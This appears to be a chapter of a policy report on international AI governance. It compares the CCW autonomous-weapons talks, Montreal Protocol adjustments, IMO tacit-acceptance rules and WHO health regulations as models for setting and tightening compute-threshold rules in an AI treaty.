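Russia argues that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, the American delegate praised the experts' text but asked for several more years to clarify how current law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

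Israel has also resisted, joining Russia and the United States in opposing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Many other governments supported the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In October 2026, all three countries also voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, which passed in committee by 163 votes to five. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes a comparable vote in December 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. So the American and Israeli positions hardened while the experts were finding common ground.

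China abstained in October, and a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* called its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The Romanian outlet Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were open to one. It also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey argued for a non-binding agreement. France's inclusion is hard to reconcile with its delegate's statement in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but the list suggests that the reluctance extends well beyond three governments.

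### The conference of November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). By then, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. Campaigners wanted a one-year deadline for a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

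The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November, when Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The objection prevented the parties from adopting an agenda, so delegates spent much of the week in closed informal talks. Russia had disrupted earlier meetings in a similar way. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia forced that year's annual meeting into informal mode, and Reaching Critical Will reports that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

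By the last night the parties seemed fairly close. A draft seen by the news agency AFP proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and could add further rules where appropriate. One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries were standing behind Russia.

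The talks ended on 21 November. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties therefore chose a softer verb, which press reports translate as "develop" or "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

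### A real mandate, or two more years of talk

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was harsher, saying states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

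Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The 2023 mandate called only for elements and left out the question of legal status, whereas the new one calls for an instrument and leaves that question to the group. A deadline may also help. But the group still works by consensus, so a state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also block the word "protocol" in 2028. The most likely results seem to be a political declaration or a protocol that does little more than restate existing law.

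Even if the parties agreed on a protocol, it would come late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. If the parties adopt a protocol in late 2028 and twenty of them accept it as quickly as they accepted the earlier ones, it will enter into force in about 2031, seventeen years after the first expert meeting.

The experts did settle much of the text. The American delegate noted in September that the group had long been unable to agree on a description of these weapons, and by then all the parties had accepted one. But they could accept it partly because the mandate left its legal status open. A government may accept a definition in a report but refuse it in a protocol, where the definition would determine which of that government's own weapons are illegal.

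Consensus also gave the states least willing to be bound as much say over the wording as those ready to ratify. In September the majority accepted a weaker text to keep Russia and the United States in the consensus, but in November it got no commitment to a binding version in return. American officials could fairly reply that they never promised one, since the mandate said the text would not prejudge the outcome. The thirty states with the reporting rule could face the same problem. Even if their experts agreed on exactly how to count the FLOP in a training run, a government could still refuse to report any.

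### Leaving the consensus forum

The governments that want a treaty sooner could stay within the CCW and use Article 8, which lets 65 parties bring about a conference. In September, Panama suggested looking into this. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had already counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate, but some of them may not want to force a conference. South Africa, for example, wants a mandate to negotiate but values a forum that includes states with very different security interests.

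An Article 8 conference would also have to decide what "in the same manner as this Convention" means. If the phrase requires consensus, Russia could attend and block the protocol there. If it doesn't, the conference could use the Vienna Convention's default rule, a two-thirds majority. Russia would no doubt call the result invalid, but the protocol would not bind Russia.

The General Assembly is another option, because it can open negotiations or adopt a text by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the export of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3, and it entered into force in December 2014. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not join. China abstained in the vote but joined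 in 2020, so a major power that dislikes how a treaty was adopted may still accept it later.

Willing states could also follow Norway's example and negotiate separately. After the 2021 review conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, compared the situation to the one that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Supporters negotiated those treaties quickly because they could proceed without the objectors.

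Leaving the CCW would give up its main advantage, which is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to it. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons were not parties. Supporters of a separate treaty reply that it can also affect countries that don't join, by making a weapon disreputable. Cluster munitions offer some evidence for this. Textron, the last American company to make them, stopped in 2016 although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them.

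The effect seems to weaken in wartime. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia has used them throughout the war. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and by early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Russia belongs to neither treaty, and a government that feels threatened finds it hard to keep a ban that a likely enemy has not accepted.

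Stigma would probably do less for rules on AI. Investigators can find an unexploded bomblet in a field and often work out who made it, but they may struggle to tell whether software or a person chose a drone's target. A training run in a data centre is even harder for outsiders to examine. The mine ban also protects people wherever its members fight, even if other armies keep laying mines. A treaty on reporting large training runs would achieve much less without the United States and China.

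## The ozone treaties: limits tightened by majority vote

Under the CCW, one government can block a new rule, but the ozone treaties let a majority of states make one kind of decision, which is to tighten an existing limit. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found it "astonishing" that so little had been written about this procedure. The procedure is probably the closest existing model for a compute limit that has to change faster than states can ratify.

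### Three layers of obligation

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy that ozone.

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a framework convention. Its parties agreed to take "appropriate measures", co-operate on research and share information, but accepted no duty to cut any chemical. The first binding limits came with the Montreal Protocol, which states adopted in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989, once enough of the large consumers had joined. The protocol covered several CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. The convention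 and the protocol each have 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), so every member of the United Nations belongs to both.

The third layer consists of the changes made since 1987. Five amendments have added substances and institutions, and each binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments change the limits on substances that the protocol already controls, and they need no ratification.

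### From assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the protocol sets out the adjustment procedure, and the current text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*. (The secretariat is the UN office in Nairobi that serves the ozone treaties.)

An adjustment has to be based on an expert assessment. Article 6 requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of specialists. One of the three current panels covers atmospheric science, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies whether substitutes exist and what they cost. The panels cannot change a limit themselves, but they give governments a common set of findings to argue from.

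In practice, one or more parties then make a proposal, though Article 2(9) does not specify who may do so. The secretariat must send the proposal to all the other parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.

At the meeting, the parties must "make every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposed adjustment then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the developed ones. If 180 parties voted, it would need 120 votes. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties, so they could supply all 120, but the adjustment would still fail unless most of the developed countries voting supported it.

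The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds in favour to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users most of the power. The parties replaced that condition with the double majority in 1990, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) shows. Since then, no state has had a veto, however much it produces or consumes.

After the decision, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, notifies every party. The new limit takes effect six months later unless the parties have set another date. A government cannot opt out of the limit, but it can leave the protocol on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. No state has done so, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments may still have to change national law to carry out an adjustment. In 2006 an American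 court declined to enforce a decision by the parties as domestic law, though that decision was not an adjustment.

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without ever using the majority vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for a later deadline or an exemption instead of refusing. But no large state has had to obey an ozone limit it voted against, so it is unclear whether one would.

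### How the CFC limits changed

The parties can tighten limits substantially through adjustments. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, and two adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the dates of the first, and the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* covers the second.

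| Decision | CFC limit for developed countries | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol, September 1987 | 50 percent of 1986 levels by 1999 | January 1989 |
| London adjustment, June 1990 | Zero by 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | Zero by 1996 | September 1993 |

Both adjustments took effect within ten months. At the same two meetings, the parties also adopted amendments to control more chemicals. The London Amendment entered into force in August 1992 and the Copenhagen Amendment in June 1994, but many states were slow to ratify them. By September 1999, according to DeSombre, the protocol had 170 parties, but only 136 had accepted the London Amendment and 99 the Copenhagen Amendment. All or nearly all states eventually ratified both.

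Some adjustments are tiny. In December 1995, the parties tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder ozone-depleting chemicals first used as replacements for CFCs. A developed country's limit had been its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1 percent of its CFC consumption that year. The legal text, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight". The change took effect for all parties in August 1996.

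Some of the tighter limits impose large costs on countries that joined on easier terms. In 2007, the parties moved the developing countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance after that for servicing old equipment. The decision bound China, the largest producer of HCFCs.

An adjustment can also loosen a rule. In 2018, the parties let developed countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs after 2020 for servicing fire-protection equipment and a few other purposes.

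### New substances and the Kigali Amendment

The parties cannot use an adjustment to control a new substance. Article 2(10) requires them to use the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention. They can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but each state then chooses whether to ratify it.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the most recent example. Companies adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The existing limits did not apply to HFCs, so the parties could not restrict HFCs by tightening those limits. Negotiations to add them took seven years and ended after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016.

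The Kigali Amendment needed 20 ratifications. It reached that number more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some of the most important states took much longer. China accepted the amendment in June 2021 and India in September 2021. The United States ratified in October 2022, six years after adoption and a month after the Senate approved it. By October 2026, ten years after adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified and the other 23 were still not bound.

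The delay did less harm than one might expect from the dates, because neither China nor India missed a deadline by joining late. China's limits began only in 2024, and India's begin in 2028. The amendment will restrict HFC trade with states that stay outside it, but not until 2033.

Once a state has ratified the HFC amendment, the adjustment procedure applies to it for HFCs too. Each new substance requires one slow round of ratification, after which the parties can tighten its limits quickly.

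Listing a substance in the treaty does not by itself let the parties limit it by adjustment. The London Amendment of 1990 put HCFCs in an annex as "transitional substances", which the parties had to report but did not have to cut. Because HCFCs were not yet controlled substances, limiting them took a second amendment, at Copenhagen in 1992.

### Applying the rule to compute limits

Suppose the thirty states go beyond their reporting rule and ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, in a treaty that copies Article 2(9). Two years later, an expert panel finds that developers can get the same capabilities from much less computation, and several parties propose lowering the limit to 3 × 10²⁶. This would be an adjustment, since it changes the figure for an activity that the treaty already restricts. If all thirty voted, twenty votes would be enough, subject to any double-majority requirement, and the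 lower limit would also bind the other ten.

Suppose the main concern becomes large-scale inference, the computation used to run a model after training. A developer could stay within the training limit and get much better results by letting the model work longer on each problem, or by running thousands of copies at once. Limiting inference would regulate a new activity, so it would need an amendment, which the states with the largest data centres could decline to ratify.

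The drafters could make some of these cases easier by copying another part of Article 2(9). The ozone limits apply to groups of chemicals, and each chemical is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. The parties can adjust those weights as well. An AI treaty could give different weights to different kinds of training computation. Calculations at low numerical precision cost developers less, so the parties might decide to count them at less than full weight and adjust that weight later. The drafters could also include a very generous limit on inference in the original treaty, which the parties could tighten later without the extra step that HCFCs needed. A cautious government would probably recognize that the limit could be tightened this way and object before signing.

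Even this procedure may be too slow for AI. The rules required six months' notice before each meeting, and the London, Copenhagen and 1995 HCFC adjustments then took eight to ten months to enter into force, so at least 14 to 16 months passed between a proposal and a binding limit. Researchers estimated that the computation language models needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months up to 2023. At that rate, it falls by nearly three-quarters in 15 months, so a limit on computation could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect.

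The parties could shorten the notice periods or, like the ozone negotiators, agree on a schedule of cuts in advance. The limit might halve each year unless the conference decided otherwise, and adjustments would then only correct the schedule.

The voting rule is harder to copy. The ozone treaty's double majority protects developed and developing countries as groups, each with dozens of members, so no single government can block a decision. In an AI treaty, requiring a separate majority of the states with frontier developers could give the United States and China each a veto. The original ozone rule, based on consumption, has a similar problem. If votes counted in proportion to computing power, the United States could probably block any change by itself, since most estimates place well over half of the world's AI computing capacity there.

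### Is AI enough like ozone?

The ozone treaties succeeded partly because there were few producers, workable substitutes, trade restrictions on non-members, and money for poorer countries. Few people, if any, argue in detail that AI shares all four conditions. Finke comes closest to borrowing the ozone model. His proposal, which assumes that the NATO members and China join, follows the Vienna Convention by leaving a difficult question for later. The convention postponed setting limits, but Finke would impose a compute limit from the first day and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for raising it. He makes this change because AI development is fast and exponential, while ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear.

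Villalobos and Maas are more sceptical of such borrowing. They warn that many proposals for AI institutions rest on superficial analogies and could lead states to copy arrangements that do not suit AI. DeSombre's work on environmental treaties, written long before the current debate, supports similar caution. She thought the ozone process was remarkable but also unusually lucky, because the chemicals were specific and man-made and had fairly limited uses. General-purpose AI models can be put to a much wider range of uses.

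AI best meets the condition of having few producers, since a few companies train the largest models and depend on a few chip suppliers. But those companies and their governments would also bear most of the burden of a limit.

Substitutes are a bigger difficulty. DeSombre notes that no replacement for CFCs was readily available when the talks began, and companies expected any replacement to be expensive. Strict American rules pushed firms to develop replacements. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, then supported international limits, partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs, and firms with new chemicals to sell stood to gain from a ban. Supporters of an AI treaty could therefore argue that states should not wait for substitutes, because regulation creates them. They can also point to some interest within the industry. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic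 and Google DeepMind favoured slower development in a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum, although they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

But a substitute for computation, unlike a substitute for CFCs, would leave the danger in place. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold and no longer damages the ozone layer. A model that reaches the same capability with less computation and better training data is just as dangerous. Finke accepts that, for this reason, a compute limit would not stop AI progress. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit just to hold the risk steady, or regulate capabilities directly.

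Trade restrictions would persuade some countries to join an AI treaty. The Montreal Protocol banned imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The London Amendment also treated a party as an outsider for any substance whose limits it had not accepted, so a state that refused an amendment could lose its trade in the chemicals that amendment covered. The parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to states outside it. This would put pressure on most governments, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or on China, which is building its own supply. Trained models would also be harder to stop at a border than shipments of gas, because they can be sent as computer files.

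The parties added the fourth condition, funding, in London in 1990 by agreeing to set up a Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries the agreed extra costs of complying with the limits. Under the London text, if a developing country gives notice that it cannot comply because the money is inadequate, the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. The fund is now under some strain. In November 2026, the parties agreed in Kigali on $695 million for the next three years, of which $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The technology panel had estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

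Poorer countries would give up little under a compute limit, since they don't train frontier models. They would be more likely to ask for access to models and computing power in return for joining. Governments could offer this, but they would need the companies that own both to co-operate.

The ozone treaties also have an advantage unrelated to their design, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2025, the protocol's panels reported that emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, were 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than the reported and estimated total. They couldn't fully explain the gap, but the measurements showed that the official figures were wrong. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the image can't show whether the chips inside are training a model above the limit or answering customers' questions.

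This matters more for AI because a state that secretly breaks a limit could gain a military or economic lead, whereas a country that kept making CFCs after its rivals stopped gained little beyond cheaper refrigerators. An outvoted government would probably want proof that its rivals were complying before it cut its own training runs.

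## Shipping and health rules that bind unless states object

An outvoted party to the Montreal Protocol must obey the tighter limit or leave the treaty. The main shipping treaties offer a third choice through a procedure called tacit acceptance. A government that objects to a new technical rule in time is generally not bound by it, even if too few others object to block the rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency in London that regulates shipping, has used this procedure since the 1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a related procedure for its rules on the international spread of disease, but no number of objections can block a change for the governments that don't object.

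### Why shipping states gave up on active acceptance

In November 1965 the passenger ship Yarmouth Castle caught fire between Miami and Nassau, and 90 people died. Governments agreed on stricter fire protection the next year, in amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The amendments could take effect only if two-thirds of the parties accepted them, and too few ever did. Several more sets of amendments, the last in 1973, failed for the same reason. The US Congress had already passed a law in 1966 that held ships carrying passengers from American ports to the new fire standards.

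Few governments seem to have opposed these changes, but each had to actively accept them, and approving rules on matters such as fire doors was a low priority for most. The number of acceptances needed to reach two-thirds also rose as more states joined the convention.

In 1974 the governments replaced the whole convention and changed how its technical chapters are amended. Under the new SOLAS, a government that does nothing now counts as accepting an amendment to those chapters. States still had to ratify the new convention itself, so it entered into force only in May 1980, but amendments then took effect regularly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, a conference adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure for its annexes.

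### How many objections stop a change

The exact rules differ slightly between treaties. The third column covers the 2004 convention on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species.

| | SOLAS, technical chapters | MARPOL, annexes | Ballast water, annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before governments consider a proposal | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Votes needed for adoption | Two-thirds of parties voting | Two-thirds of parties voting | Two-thirds of parties voting |
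| Time to object | 2 years, or a different period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months | 12 months, unless the committee sets another date |
| Objections that stop the change | More than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage | At least a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage | More than a third of the parties |
| Further wait before entry into force | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

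A rule normally takes at least 18 months after adoption to become binding under SOLAS and at least 16 under MARPOL. In 1994 the SOLAS parties agreed that a conference could cut the objection period to six months in exceptional circumstances. Amendments to the articles of both conventions still need active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

A country's tonnage includes every ship on its register, whoever owns it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for foreign owners, together account for more than two-fifths of the world total, so they could come close to blocking a change by themselves. The United States has about one percent.

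A state whose objection fails to stop an amendment is still not bound by it, but its ships may have to comply in the ports of states that are. MARPOL treats the objecting state as a non-party for that amendment, and it requires parties to treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than their own. If the United States objected to a fuel rule and the Netherlands accepted it, an American ship calling at Rotterdam would probably have to comply.

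### An ordinary case: cleaner fuel in the North-East Atlantic

Governments decide on changes to MARPOL in the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee. At its session of 27 April to 1 May 2026, the committee made the North-East Atlantic an emission control area, where ships must meet stricter limits on sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and particulates (IMO, *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session*, 2026). The change enters into force on 1 September 2027 (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*). Governments can object until six months before then, or about 1 March 2027. Under MARPOL, the sulphur limit in a new area applies to ships one year after the area enters into force. No government has to ratify the change, though many will need to update national law.

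The committee also approved a draft revised annex to the ballast water convention and scheduled it for adoption at the next session, which ended on 4 December. In its briefing *IMO MEPC 84*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, expected the annex to take effect in spring 2028, about a year and a half after that session.

Even the emission control area was adopted late. The committee had planned to adopt it in October 2025, but a dispute over another agenda item delayed it, as Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025) describes.

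### The Net-Zero Framework

That item was the Net-Zero Framework, a proposed new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. It would limit the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy, tighten the limit over time, and charge ships that exceed it. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The charges would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

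In April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Approval only sends a text forward for adoption. The *MEPC 83 Meeting Summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, points out that the vote was not a formal decision under MARPOL's amendment article. It listed adoption as planned for October 2025 and entry into force for 1 March 2027.

After the April vote, the opponents' best chance was to prevent adoption. Blocking the measure after adoption would have required objections from 36 of the roughly 108 parties to Annex VI, or from states with half the world's tonnage, and only 16 governments had voted no.

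Before the October session, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). On the last day, 17 October, governments voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters had by then realised they might not win an adoption vote with sufficient authority. Adjournment required only a simple majority, while adoption required two-thirds of the Annex VI parties voting.

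The dispute resumed in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework entirely. A group of oil producers that included Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates argued for a consensus without punitive measures, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the spring session, researchers at University College London counted 59 countries that wanted to keep the framework as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it. They also found that five countries had switched back to supporting it, ten had moved from abstention to support, and two had gone the other way, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The 59 countries are still well short of two-thirds of the 110 counted.

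The governments did not vote. IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026) records that they set up a working group and allowed new amendments to the draft they had approved a year earlier. Both sides claimed success. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the US State Department took credit for getting alternatives without a carbon price under discussion, while other delegations maintained that the framework was still the central text.

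The working group met in September and again in late November without settling the differences. On 30 November, the first day of its meeting, the committee decided not to resume the adjourned session that was meant to adopt the framework, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). An observer from a German conservation group told the same outlet that Argentina, Liberia and Panama had opposed the framework alongside the United States and Saudi Arabia. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

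The session ended on 4 December with a three-page outline. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates it was "tangible progress" towards one set of draft amendments, but "it is not agreed text". The outline is clearly weaker than the framework in one respect. It would let companies meet their targets by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It also replaces the two tiers of emission targets with a single tier that splits later, on a date governments have yet to agree.

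Talks continue in April and October 2027. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that any carbon price will now start in 2029 at the earliest, with 2030 as the first possible compliance year.

Reopening the text adds to the delay, because governments must have six months to study any substantive change before they adopt it. Dominguez pointed this out at the start of the December session, and Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026) reports that he also wanted to avoid another divisive vote. Governments usually introduce such notice periods to protect states from surprises, but this one also lets opponents of the rule gain half a year by winning a substantive concession.

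### The request for explicit acceptance

The United States and its allies also tried to make the change require active acceptance if they lost the adoption vote. MARPOL allows the committee to set this requirement when it adopts a change to an annex. The change then takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage between them, have accepted it. The committee's practice is to use tacit acceptance, which counts silence as acceptance.

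Opponents of the framework asked for this explicit procedure at the October 2025 session. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* describes the request as a late attempt to make the framework easier to block. BIMCO (2025), an association of shipowners, reports that many governments supported the request, while others insisted that the IMO keep to its usual procedure. The United States repeated the request in writing before the spring 2026 session, calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" (quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*).

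Under tacit acceptance, opponents would have to find 36 governments willing to object in writing, or persuade the big ship registers to do so. Explicit acceptance would instead require supporters to get 72 governments to complete their national procedures. Liberia and Panama together register roughly 30 percent of world tonnage, so if they did nothing, states with most of the remaining tonnage would have to accept. The framework could easily have failed to enter into force, as the fire safety rules of 1966 did.

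The American request has a reasonable argument behind it. The parties agreed to tacit acceptance for technical standards, and a worldwide charge on emissions is a different kind of obligation. BIMCO reports that several governments had doubted whether MARPOL could be used for an economic measure, although the IMO's legal division advised that it could if the parties so decided. A state could raise the same objection if a conference with power over a compute threshold tried to introduce a licence for training. MARPOL, however, lets the committee choose explicit acceptance for an unusual case, so a majority that keeps tacit acceptance is at least acting within the treaty's text.

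It is less clear whether tacit acceptance caused the fight over adoption, because governments have also fought hard over adoption in the talks on autonomous weapons, where a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. But opponents of the shipping framework did care about how states would accept it after adoption, since they asked to change that procedure. If the framework had faced a slow ratification, they could have let it pass and then quietly ignored it, but under the usual tacit acceptance procedure they had to block its adoption.

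### Health rules that each state can reject

The International Health Regulations govern how countries detect and report outbreaks that could cross borders, and what they may do to travel and trade in response. They have 196 parties, including every member of the WHO. The WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt regulations on a few technical subjects by a simple majority, although in practice governments look for consensus. Regulations adopted this way bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. A state that rejects a change stays under the old version, and its rejection does not affect other states. A state can also accept most of a change and enter a reservation to the rest.

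The latest amendments followed the Covid-19 pandemic. Among other things, they create a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee to help governments carry them out. The assembly adopted them by consensus on 1 June 2024. (The pandemic agreement that it adopted a year later needs ordinary ratification, and governments have yet to finish one of its annexes.)

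The WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Most governments had ten months from that date to reject the amendments, which were due to take effect twelve months after the notice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | The assembly adopts the amendments |
| 19 September 2024 | The WHO notifies governments |
| 18 July 2025 | The United States announces its rejection |
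| 19 July 2025 | Deadline for most states to reject |
| 19 September 2025 | Entry into force for most states |

The amendments became binding law in most of the world less than sixteen months after adoption. Under an ordinary amendment procedure, many of the same governments would probably still be waiting for parliamentary time.

The United States was already leaving the WHO by then. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments were vague and threatened American sovereignty, although the amendments give the WHO no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. Israel and Italy also rejected them. These rejections did not delay the amendments for other countries, and the three governments still have their older duties, including the duty to notify the WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

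The procedure can leave different states on different timetables. In 2022 the assembly shortened the deadlines for future amendments, a change the United States had pushed for. A few states, including Iran and New Zealand, rejected it, so the older periods of 18 months to reject and 24 months to entry into force still applied to them for the 2024 amendments. A secretariat can track these differences, but doing so gets harder with each round of changes.

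### If the objector hosts most frontier training

Suppose the United States is one of the thirty states with the reporting rule, that most training runs above the threshold take place there, and that the conference votes to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the treaty copied MARPOL's first test, ten objections would stop the change for everyone, so the United States would need nine allies. Copying the tonnage test would be more dangerous, because its obvious equivalent is a share of the world's AI computing power, and that would probably let the United States block the change alone. In shipping, a government that wants to block a rule this way has to win over the countries with big ship registers, but in AI the United States would be both the main objector and the main "register". The drafters could leave this test out, as the ballast water convention does.

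That would preserve the lower threshold, but the United States would not have to report at it, because the shipping treaties also exempt a state that objects. The exemption would be much more useful to an objecting state in AI. Ships have to enter foreign ports, where other governments can apply the rule to them, but a developer can carry out an entire training run at home. Its government could object, keep the old threshold and lose very little, so it would have no particular need to threaten anyone over the vote.

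The other parties could try to create the equivalent of a port by making access to their markets or exports of chipmaking equipment conditional on reporting at the lower threshold. An exemption would then no longer protect American companies, and the United States would have the same reason to prevent adoption as it had with shipping fees. Small countries in the conference might then face threats like those of 2025 and 2026. So the parties may have to choose between a rule that is easy to adopt because the main developer can ignore it and a rule with real consequences that the conference might never adopt.

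An opt-out like the one in the health rules would avoid most of that fight. The lower threshold would take effect on time in the other twenty-nine states, and the United States would still have to report runs above 10²⁶. A state can withdraw its rejection of a health amendment at any time, so under the same rule a later administration could accept the lower threshold without new negotiations. Until then, the treaty would not cover most of the additional runs the other parties wanted reported.

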